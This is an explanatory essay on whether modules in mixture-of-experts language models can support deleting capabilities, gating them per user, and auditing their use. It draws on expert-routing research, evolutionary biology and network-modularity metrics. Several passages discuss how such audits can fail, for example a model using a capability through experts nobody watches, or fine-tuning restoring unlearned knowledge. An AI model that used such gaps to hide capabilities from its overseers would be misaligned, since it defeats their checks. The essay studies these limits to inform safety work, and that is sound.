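# Can the modules that form inside neural networks be relied on for removing capabilities and for auditing?

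## What a module is, and what removal, containment and auditing need from it

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that work largely independently. Engineers build it into software and machinery, and biologists find it in bodies, brains and the gene networks that control development. Artificial neural networks get their abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the network predicts its training data well. Training doesn't require each ability to be confined to one part of the network, but some trained networks do show a division of labour.

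If a language model's knowledge of virology were confined to one identifiable part, the developer could delete that part before release, switch it on only for vetted laboratories, or monitor it for signs of use. How well any of this works depends on how cleanly that part is separated from the rest of the model, and on what one means by a module.

### Dense networks and mixtures of experts

Most current language models are Transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed about it so far. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately, and the layer adds the result back to that hidden state. In a dense network, every parameter takes part in processing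 every input. Questions about French verbs and viral capsids use the same parameters, so a developer who wants to remove one subject has no separate part of the network to delete.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feed-forward part of its layers into many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small learned layer, the router, makes the choice. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the standard layer as follows. The router turns the hidden state $x_t$ of token $t$ into one score per expert. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive shares $p_t$ that sum to one. The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest shares and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its share:

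$$y_t = \sum_{i \in K_t} p_{t,i} \, E_i(x_t) + S_1(x_t) + \dots + S_m(x_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the layer's output, $K_t$ is the set of $k$ experts the router selects for this token, $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $p_{t,i}$ is its share. $S_1$ to $S_m$ are the shared experts, which are active for every token. Suppose a router gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into shares of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the third and fourth experts are not used for this token, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, plus the shared experts' contribution.

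In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue for shared experts. They saw two obstacles to specialisation in earlier designs. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on very different subjects and has to store a mixture of knowledge. Tokens on every subject also need some common knowledge, so many experts learn the same things. The researchers therefore split the experts into smaller ones, used more of them at once, and set a few aside as shared experts for the common knowledge. Choosing 8 experts out of 64 instead of 2 out of 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than four billion.

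Command A+, which Cohere released on 20 May 2026, shows how large such a model can be. Its model card lists 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any one token, and 128 experts, of which 8 are active, plus one shared expert. These rounded figures imply that about 206 billion parameters belong to the routed experts and about 12 billion to parts that always run (attention, the shared expert, and the input and output tables). So close to half of the parameters active for a token are in parts that routing cannot switch off and that deleting routed experts would leave unchanged.

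Routers need supervision during training. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training, while the others stay nearly useless. The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, made standard, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

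where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average share that the router gives expert $i$ over a batch of text. In words: for each expert, multiply how often the router uses it by how strongly the router favours it, then add up. When the load is perfectly even, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/n$, the sum is $1/n$, and the factor $n$ brings the total back to $\alpha$ whatever the number of experts. If every token went to one expert with full confidence, the penalty would be $n$ times as large. Fedus and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, enough to even out the load without drowning the main task of predicting text.

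No term in this loss refers to subject matter. An expert that handled only virology would count as under-used, because virology is rare in ordinary text, and the penalty would push the router to send it other material. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that stronger balancing can hurt the main task where it conflicts with specialisation. A newer method, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), replaces the penalty with a bias added to each expert's score. The method lowers the bias when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is idle. The bias affects which experts run but not the weights of their outputs. Command A+ uses this type of bias, and computes the weights with a normalised sigmoid over the chosen experts' scores instead of the softmax. Balancing with a bias removes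 the interfering gradients but still pushes the router towards using all experts equally.

### Structural modules and functional modules

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of parts that interact more within themselves than with the rest of a system. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after some hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at one temperature. In a table of heat-flow rates between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room,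 and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, when one temperature per room is enough to describe the building.

Simon added that an economy also looks nearly decomposable, except for consumption, which has strong links to almost every industry. In an MoE model, attention and the shared expert are the equivalent exceptions.

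A structural module, in Simon's sense, is a part of a network that interacts more within itself than with the rest. A functional module is a part whose loss damages one ability and spares the others. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model come close to being structural modules by design, because those in the same layer have no connections to each other. However, they all add to the same hidden state, which every expert in the next layer can read. Whether an expert is also a functional module depends on what it learned in training. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons in the experts of six models. The neurons most important for a subject were fairly consistent. The sets found using two samples of text overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent when the samples were on the same subject, compared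 with 15 to 24 per cent when they were on different subjects. But those neurons were in experts that served several subjects.

A small experiment shows that the function of a network's parts cannot be inferred from structure alone. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. The researchers varied the number of connections between the halves and measured structure with the modularity score Q, the share of connections that fall inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. For two equal groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5. At a Q of 0.35, which most people would call a clearly divided network,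 the halves could show little or no specialisation in their own digits. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections existed. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialisation also requires a task with meaningfully separable features. These are toy networks, and the thresholds need not hold for language models.

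Observing which part of a network is active during a task is not enough either, because a part can be active without affecting the result. Functional specialisation, as neuroscientists often use the term and as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines it, means that a task consistently recruits one part of a system. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) therefore treat modularity as a causal claim and test it by ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what it contributed. This is simple in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, where setting the unwanted experts' scores to minus infinity before the router chooses makes it pick the next-best experts instead. Of six groups of experts that they tested in Command A+, only the Arabic group met their strictest standard.

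### How modules come about

Emergent modules can be unforced or encouraged. Unforced modules form under ordinary training, as any modules in Command A+ did. Encouraged modules form because the training rule favours grouping, though no label determines what goes where. The EMO model, for example, selects the experts for all tokens in a document from a common pool. In both cases, someone has to find out after training what each module contains.

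Labelled data determine in advance what each assigned module learns. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), each expert belongs to a labelled domain such as law or medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method without a router. It adds small modules to a dense network and uses the label on each batch of training text to decide which module learns from it. Assignment requires someone to know before training which capabilities will matter, and to label the data well enough to separate them.

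### What each use demands

For removal to work, the rest of the model must lack the capability once the module is gone, and other abilities must survive. Researchers represent the capability to be removed with a dataset called the forget set, and the abilities to be kept with another called the retain set. After a successful removal, the model does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. Selectivity is how little the removal damages other abilities compared with the targeted one.

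Alternatives to deleting a module include unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge without retraining from scratch, and the easier practice of training a model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the capability in place, and Roland and colleagues point out that brief further training can restore what unlearning removed. The natural comparison is a model that never saw the material. In *DEMix Layers*, switching off a domain's expert raised average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, while a model trained without the domain scored 30.6.

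Containment needs everything that removal needs, and the developer must also be able to switch the module on or off for each user. Roland and colleagues call the set of capabilities a user receives a capability profile. Training a separate model for each profile would be safest, but the cost grows with every profile. One model with detachable modules would avoid that, provided the modules also work in combination. Four modules give sixteen possible profiles, and a virologist who also needs the cybersecurity module should not get a worse model for having both. Unlike removal, containment works only while the developer keeps the weights private, since anyone who can download the whole model can switch the module back on.

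Auditing requires the module to be active whenever the capability is in use. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that if a model answers a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts associated with creative writing, the mismatch may deserve a closer look. Damage to other abilities does not matter for such a check, because nothing is deleted. But the audit is unreliable if the model can exercise a dangerous capability through experts that nobody is watching, since inactivity in the watched experts would not show that the capability is unused. A module that is also active for harmless work causes false alarms, which are a milder problem.

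### Sufficient and necessary sets of experts

Much of the evidence on expert groups comes from engineers who want to save memory. They keep the experts that matter for one subject, discard the others, and check that the model still performs. Testing removal would require discarding the experts that matter for the subject and checking that the model can no longer perform on it.

An invented model has a single layer of six experts. During training, A came to handle algebra, B arithmetic, C step-by-step argument of every kind, D computer code, E everyday prose and F dialogue. The full model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems. With only A, B and C, it still solves 78, so those three are sufficient for mathematics. But they aren't necessary. When they are deleted instead, the router sends the mathematical tokens to D, which learned a good deal of arithmetic and algebra from program code, and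 the model solves 60. A developer who had run only the first test would delete A, B and C and release a model that can still do mathematics but, without C, is worse at step-by-step argument on every other subject.

Removing a capability requires a set of experts that is necessary for that capability and unnecessary for the rest. If the model could not parse questions without E, deleting E would stop it from answering questions about history and cookery as well as mathematics.

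DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer, shows a similar pattern. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Experts in each layer | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.08 |
| Only the 128 rated most useful for mathematics | 79.17 |
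| Only the 64 rated most useful for mathematics | 72.81 |
| All except those prominent in mathematics alone | 67.33 |

Half of the experts were enough to match the full model. Yet deleting the experts that ranked in the top 128 for mathematics, but not for science or code, lowered the mathematics score by less than ten points. The comparison is inexact, because the researchers chose the kept and the deleted experts by different rules, and the deleted set left out every expert that mathematics shares with another subject. The deletion was fairly selective, since science fell by less than two points and code rose slightly, but it came nowhere near removing the model's mathematical ability.

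The overlap between subjects helps to explain this. *PreMoE* (2025) reports that in the same model different subjects share 80 to 86 per cent of their 128 most useful experts but only 4 to 16 per cent of their top two. A set large enough to be sufficient for mathematics therefore consists mostly of general-purpose experts, and deleting all of it would damage performance across subjects. Redundancy also helps to explain it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports that removing up to seven of the eight active experts in a layer of OLMoE, a small open MoE model, increased median prediction error by less than 0.02 nats, which is close to zero. In the last layer tested, however, the error rose sharply for a minority of tokens.

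Sufficiency is not guaranteed either. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only a quarter of the experts in each model, an ordinary MoE model lost about ten percentage points on subject tests, while EMO lost about one. This is good evidence that a quarter of EMO's experts can do a subject's work alone, but it doesn't show whether the other three quarters could do it too. An auditor faces the same uncertainty. In the invented model, a sum written as a line of Python would go to D, and A and B would stay inactive.

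## When evolution produces modules, and what that predicts for trained networks

Ordinary training does not require any group of experts to be both sufficient and necessary for one capability. Natural selection does not require modules either, since it favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whatever their internal structure. Yet animals, plants and bacteria consist largely of parts that work and evolve fairly independently. Biologists disagree about why and propose different conditions under which modules form. Several of those conditions have counterparts in network training.

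### Pleiotropy and evolvability

In 1995, Halder and colleagues switched on a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless* in tissues where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. The extra eyes had corneas, pigment and light receptors, and responded to light. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) take this as a sign that the eye is a module in the genome as well as in the body, because one genetic change produced a whole eye in a new place with the relations among its parts intact.

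Other genes have more scattered effects. Pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits. For example, a mutation might give a bird a longer beak, which helps it feed, but also shorter wings, which make it easier to catch. If this leaves the bird worse off overall, selection removes the mutation and the longer beak is lost. Mutations that improve one trait without harming another are rarer when each gene affects more traits. Wagner and Altenberg call a genome's ability to produce useful variants by random change evolvability, and they argue that it depends on limiting pleiotropy. They define a modular organism as one in which each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is the functional module.

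Two attempts to evolve computer programs allow a direct comparison. In 1959 Friedberg tried randomly altering programs' code, but the mutations scrambled what the programs did. Koza succeeded in 1992 by exchanging whole branches of a program's structure. Both used mutation or recombination followed by selection, but Koza's representation kept working pieces together.

Modularity affects how an organism's descendants vary but gives the organism itself no advantage, so its usefulness does not explain how it arose. Selection can act on it only through some other trait, and Wagner and Altenberg considered several ways this could happen. If the environment pushes one trait in a new direction while the others have to stay as they are, selection should favour genes that suppress side effects on the others. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, this did change how readily the traits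 varied, but the change continued for about 4,000 generations, during which the trait being pushed moved by about 14 standard deviations. Genes that speed up adaptation might also spread together with the good mutations they make possible, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and soon separates the two. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that too little was yet known to choose among these explanations.

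The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Orr found that in a standard geometrical model of adaptation, organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, a "cost of complexity". In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) changed the model in various ways, including letting each mutation affect only some of the traits. These changes reduced the cost only to a limited extent.

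### Goals that change but share their parts

Kashtan and Alon proposed a more specific mechanism in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits made of NAND gates, simple components whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Mutations rewired a fixed number of gates, and a circuit's fitness depended on how well it computed a target function of four binary inputs. The first target was

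$$G_1 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. This problem divides neatly into two XOR problems and a final combining step. With $G_1$ as a constant target, evolution took about 9,000 generations on average to find a working circuit, and the circuits it found were not modular at all.

Kashtan and Alon then alternated the target between $G_1$ and $G_2$, which has OR in place of AND. The circuits evolved a separate part for each XOR, and in the published examples two mutations were enough to convert a circuit from one target to the other. A tangled circuit can compute $G_1$ perfectly, but turning it into a circuit for $G_2$ may require many changes at once. A circuit with two XOR parts needs a change only where their outputs meet, so modular lineages recover first after every switch and leave more descendants. A similar experiment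 with small neural networks gave similar results. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described the mechanism with a mathematical model that can be solved exactly.

This argument requires that successive goals contain the same sub-problems and change often enough that a circuit does not lose its modular structure between changes. It does not explain some natural modules. For example, the gene network that lays out the segments of an insect's body is a robust module, although its task has hardly changed.

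### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation of modularity that doesn't require changing goals. Nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, and selection acts directly on these effects in every generation. If networks with fewer or shorter connections tend to be modular, selection for them will produce modules as a by-product.

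Their main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. A small network with three hidden layers received each of the 256 possible patterns as input and had to output whether there was an "object" on both sides. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. Selection depended on performance alone in one condition, while in the other it also depended, a quarter of the time, on the summed squared length of the network's connections. To test evolvability, they took perfectly performing networks from each condition and changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

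| Median or share of runs | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Separate nodes that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

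Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout this space, so selection for performance alone did not favor modularity. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Replacing the connection cost with a random second objective did not have the same effect, nor did making mutations that remove connections ten times as common as mutations that add them.

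The weaker results matter more for anyone who wants to delete a capability. Even with a connection cost, 44 per cent of the runs did not separate the left inputs from the right. The cost also raised Q, though by less than on the retina task, when the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task that cannot be divided. A connection cost therefore produces structural modules whether or not the task contains separate functions for them to match.

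Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also arrange modules into a hierarchy, with better performance and faster adaptation. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) examines networks evolved to predict chaotic systems. These are reservoir networks, in which training adjusts only the output connections. The best of them did not become more modular as their connection cost fell, but stayed within a narrow band of modularity. The link that Clune and colleagues found between connection costs and modularity may therefore depend on the task and the type of network.

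### Duplication, drift and robustness

Modules can also appear without any selection for them. In one model of how protein networks grow, evolution copies a randomly chosen gene, so the new protein starts with all the interactions of the old one. The copy then loses each interaction with some probability and gains new ones with another. Solé and Fernández showed in 2003 that repeating this process can produce a modular network, but only for a fairly narrow range of the two probabilities. The model doesn't explain why real genomes should fall within that range.

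Force and colleagues (2005) modelled a gene that a single genetic switch activates in two tissues. Chance mutations can replace that switch with two separate ones, one per tissue, without affecting the organism. Each tissue's use of the gene can then evolve independently. In a small population, the separate switches can replace the single one by drift (random change in how common a variant is), though this is not the most likely outcome. In a large population, the variant with separate switches settles at a frequency of about 10 to 20 per cent, so it would be available if independent control became useful.

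Another explanation for modularity is selection for robustness. Ancel and Fontana (2000) simulated the evolution of RNA molecules under selection for folding reliably into the right shape. The molecules became modular too, because a section that folds correctly whatever its neighbours do is also unaffected by damage elsewhere.

The main dispute is whether modules come from natural selection or from biases in how mutations arise, and most of the evidence consists of simulations. Many biologists now suspect that modules require both a source of variation that readily produces modular forms and a selection pressure that keeps them. Designers of mixture-of-experts models provide the first by splitting the feed-forward layers into parts, but it is less clear whether training provides the second.

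### The same pressures under gradient descent

At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the weights together. Unlike evolution, it involves no blind mutation and no selection among a population of rival networks.

This weakens two of the biological explanations. Pleiotropy hinders evolution because a mutation that helps one trait can harm others. When a weight serves two abilities and the batch contains examples of both, the gradient already reflects both effects, and other weights can compensate in the same step. The explanation based on changing goals is also weaker, because Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits were selected for recovering faster than others when the goal changed, and a single network in training has no competitors. The connection cost carries over best to trained networks,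 since a developer can add it directly to the training loss.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, did so with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They assign every neuron a position in space and minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d_{ijk} \, |w_{ijk}|$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight of a connection, $d_{ijk}$ is its length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (a similar but smaller term covers the neurons' biases). From time to time the algorithm also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. In an ordinary dense network, exchanging two neurons together with their connections changes neither the output nor the usual penalties, so no neuron has a reason to be near any other. The length penalty removes that indifference.

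When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two unconnected halves, which is the division a developer would want. The loss of accuracy was small on most tasks. For example, accuracy in recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. However, the error on one formula rose about elevenfold, though from a very low starting point.

In another task, Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and report the remainder after division by 59. Three visible modules formed, and all three contributed to the same answer. Removing one cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on the module. The modules therefore look more like parts of a single calculation than like voters, the comparison Liu and colleagues make, because three independent voters would usually cope with the loss of one. An auditor who inferred three separate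 abilities from the three modules would be wrong.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested whether a need for robustness to noise can produce modules. They trained a dense network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Although the task was highly modular, ordinary gradient training did not produce a modular network, and neither did training with random noise of constant size in the neurons. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, the network separated into four channels.

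The mathematics explains the difference. Noise of constant size has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and that sum does not change if the network mixes its signals across neurons and unmixes them later. With noise that grows in proportion to activity, the effective penalty becomes

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2 \, h_{\ell,j}^2$$

where $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activity of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ and $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $i$ in the next layer. A busy neuron with strong connections to many others is now expensive, and mixing signals that could stay apart adds to the bill. Adding this penalty to the loss produced modules without any noise. It worked well with ReLU neurons, whose output keeps growing with their input, and less well with neurons whose output levels off. Dropout, a common technique that silences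 random neurons during training, also helped. Weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights, did not.

Qian and colleagues point out that a tangled network takes in irrelevant inputs and learns to cancel them out. The first output is then $f_1(x_1) + g_1(x_2, x_3, x_4)$, where the extra term $g_1$ adds up to zero as long as every part works. Noise disrupts the cancellation, and deleting neurons presumably would too, so removing one capability could damage others that never seemed to depend on it.

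Finding the modules takes a lot of data. They estimate that a network needs about $D \, m^D$ examples to discover that a task has $D$ independent parts, where $m$ is the number of examples needed to learn one part. If $m$ is 10, two parts take about 200 examples, four take 40,000 and six take 6 million. A learner that knew the division from the start could learn the task from about 10. The tasks in this estimate are smooth functions of a few numbers, unlike language, but the gap suggests why assigned modules may be so much easier to obtain than emergent ones.

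Changing goals can produce modules under gradient descent if the network has suitable gates. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained a network whose output is a sum of several paths, each a weight matrix multiplied by an adjustable gate, much like a small mixture-of-experts layer. Two tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no signal about which was current. Each path came to serve one task when the gates learned over 40 times faster than the weights and stayed positive and bounded. Fast gates respond to a switch before the weights change much, so a path whose gate has closed keeps what it has learned. As a path specialises, its gate also responds faster. When the researchers removed the gates' limits and speed advantage, both paths changed to fit the new task at every switch.

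Language-model training rarely includes such blocks. Developers shuffle the text, so each batch contains many subjects, and the router can choose different experts for every token. EMO requires all tokens in a document to draw on one pool of experts, which restores something like a block. Without such a rule, the data do not determine how the experts divide the work. Sandbrink and colleagues note that in mixture models many assignments of tasks to experts fit the data about equally well, which makes it hard for training to settle on a useful one.

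*Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (2025) addresses a network's version of pleiotropy by penalising experts whose gradients interfere with each other in the same underlying unit. The paper argues that modules must then emerge, but its proof assumes that every task has a single best subset of the shared parameters, which is much of what is in doubt. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that specialised modules also appeared under dense training when the modules competed in the same way. Competition may therefore matter more than sparse routing for producing modular structure, though making that structure useful when only a few modules run is a separate problem.

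### How biological modules leak

Even if training reproduced the conditions of evolution exactly, the resulting modules might not be cleanly separable, because biological ones often aren't. In Darwin's finches, one molecular pathway controls the length of the beak and another its depth. The two dimensions vary nearly independently in one species, with a genetic correlation of about 0.2, but in another the correlation is about 0.8. Interbreeding between species may be part of the reason.

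Deleting genes is the closest biological equivalent of ablation. Giaever and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one at a time, and found that only about 19 per cent were essential for growth in a rich medium. But when Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand chemical and environmental conditions, 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them. Tests in the rich medium alone would have made most of the genome look dispensable.

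Organisms can also make up for a lost gene. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi et al., 2015) studied a zebrafish gene involved in blood vessel growth. Temporarily suppressing the gene caused severe defects, while fish with a permanent mutation in it were mostly healthy. Related genes had become more active in the mutants, but not in the fish whose gene was suppressed. A network with frozen weights cannot adjust in this way, but its router can still send tokens to the next-best experts. Fine-tuning after a deletion also gives the remaining weights a chance to take over the lost function.

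### What to expect of experts

Load balancing, which discourages experts for rare subjects, has no close counterpart in these biological theories. With perfect balance and 8 of 128 experts active, each routed expert in Command A+ would handle 6.25 per cent of all tokens. If virology made up 0.1 per cent of the training text and every virology token went to the same expert, virology would still be only 1.6 per cent of the tokens that expert handled. An expert could serve a single subject only if that subject supplied at least 6.25 per cent of the text. Actual balancing is looser than this, and a model with more experts has a lower threshold, but with 8 of 1,024 experts active the threshold would still be about 0.8 per cent.

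Sparse activation puts less pressure on a network to form modules than its resemblance to a connection cost might suggest. Only a few parts run at a time, but the router picks $k$ experts for every token. The model incurs no extra penalty when those experts come from five different groups instead of one, so it isn't rewarded for keeping related work together.

Taken together, the biological theories and the experiments on small networks suggest the following for a mixture-of-experts model with ordinary training:

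1. Common and distinctive material, such as a major language or program code, should get experts of its own before any rare subject does. The clean Arabic group in Command A+ fits this if Arabic was common in its training data.
2. Experts should respond more to features that change from token to token than to the subject of a document, because the router chooses afresh for each token and the training text comes shuffled. Rules that hold the choice steady across a document should shift experts towards subjects.
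3. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should divide the work differently. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, changes of about one part in a million to the starting weights left the modules mostly in place but altered the wiring between them. A map of one model's experts would then be a poor guide to the next model.
4. Many experts should have partial substitutes, since the standard loss does not penalise duplicated knowledge. Overlap should be greatest where developers create the experts by copying the feed-forward network of a dense model, as gene duplication does with proteins.
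5. Penalties on wiring or activity should sharpen the boundaries between parts. Sharper boundaries won't guarantee separable abilities, as the three modules that shared one addition problem show.
6. Abilities that training data always call on together should end up in the same experts. Kashtan and Alon's circuits separated the two XOR problems from the step that combined them because only that step changed between goals. Text about dangerous viruses draws on the same cell biology and laboratory vocabulary as text about vaccines, so any module that forms is more likely to hold virology as a whole than its dangerous part.

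## Measuring modularity from a network's connections

The evolutionary simulations compared networks by a single number, the modularity score Q. Computing Q requires only a network's connections and a proposed division of the network into groups. This would be useful for safety work, because a developer could search a finished model for modules without first collecting test questions for every capability that might matter.

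### Newman's Q

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced Q to judge how good a proposed division of a network is. Simply counting the connections inside groups does not work, because putting every node into one group would give the highest possible count. Q therefore subtracts the connections that chance alone would put inside the groups:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(g_i, g_j)$$

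Here $m$ is the number of connections in the network, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a connection and 0 if they don't. The degree $k_i$ is the number of connections that node $i$ has, and $\delta(g_i, g_j)$ is 1 when both nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the number of connections to expect between the two nodes if every node kept its degree but chose its partners at random. For work by hand, it is easier to add up the groups:

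$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of connections inside group $c$ and $d_c$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees.

Two triangles joined by one connection form a network with 7 connections, 3 of them inside each triangle. The degrees in each triangle add up to 7, so each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. If two more connections are added between the triangles, the total rises to 9 and each triangle contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², or about 0.08. Q falls to about 0.17, even though the connections inside each triangle are the same.

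Networks with strong group structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Newman and Girvan. The highest possible score for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$, so 0.36 is high for two groups but modest for twenty. When connections are weighted, as in a neural network, the size of each weight replaces the number of connections. Large networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, but Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* shows how to find good ones quickly from the eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are the bracketed terms in the first formula.

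The scores of two networks are hard to compare if the networks differ in size or density. Biologists therefore often use a normalised version, as Kashtan and Alon did for their evolved circuits:

$$Q_{\text{norm}} = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of randomly rewired networks with the same degrees, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score such a network could reach. Suppose one network scores 0.45, its rewired versions average 0.35, and its maximum is 0.75. Its normalised score is 0.25. Another network scores 0.35, its rewired versions average 0.10, and its maximum is 0.60, so its normalised score is 0.5. The second network is more modular, although its raw Q is lower.

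### Where the score misleads

Newman and Girvan warn that group-finding algorithms always return some division, even for a completely random network. That division can have a high Q when connections are sparse. For example, a ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no groups, yet cutting it into ten arcs of ten nodes gives a Q of 0.8. A sparse random network can also score high, because it contains accidental clumps and long thin strands that can be separated by cutting few connections. A raw Q therefore means little unless it is compared with the Q of random networks of the same kind.

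Q can also miss small groups. Suppose 20 triangles are arranged in a circle, with one connection linking each to the next. Treating every triangle as its own group gives a Q of 0.70, but merging them into ten pairs gives 0.775. In a network of this size, only 0.4 connections would be expected by chance between any two triangles, so the single link between neighbours counts as evidence that they belong together. This is a serious fault for safety purposes, because a rare capability such as virology might well occupy a small group in a very large network.

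The same circle shows that many divisions can have nearly the same score. Neighbouring triangles can be paired up in two ways, which have no pair in common but both score 0.775. Splitting any one pair lowers the score by less than 0.01. A developer who deleted a module found by maximising Q might therefore delete different neurons if the search started from a different point.

### Cutting a dense network into clusters

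In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of analysis to trained image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a node and each weight as a connection, with the weight's absolute value as its strength. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they treated each filter channel as a node instead.

They scored divisions with the normalised cut, or n-cut, a close relative of Q:

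$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees. A network with a low n-cut is clusterable. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it. For the two triangles, this share is 14 per cent with one joining connection and 33 per cent with three.

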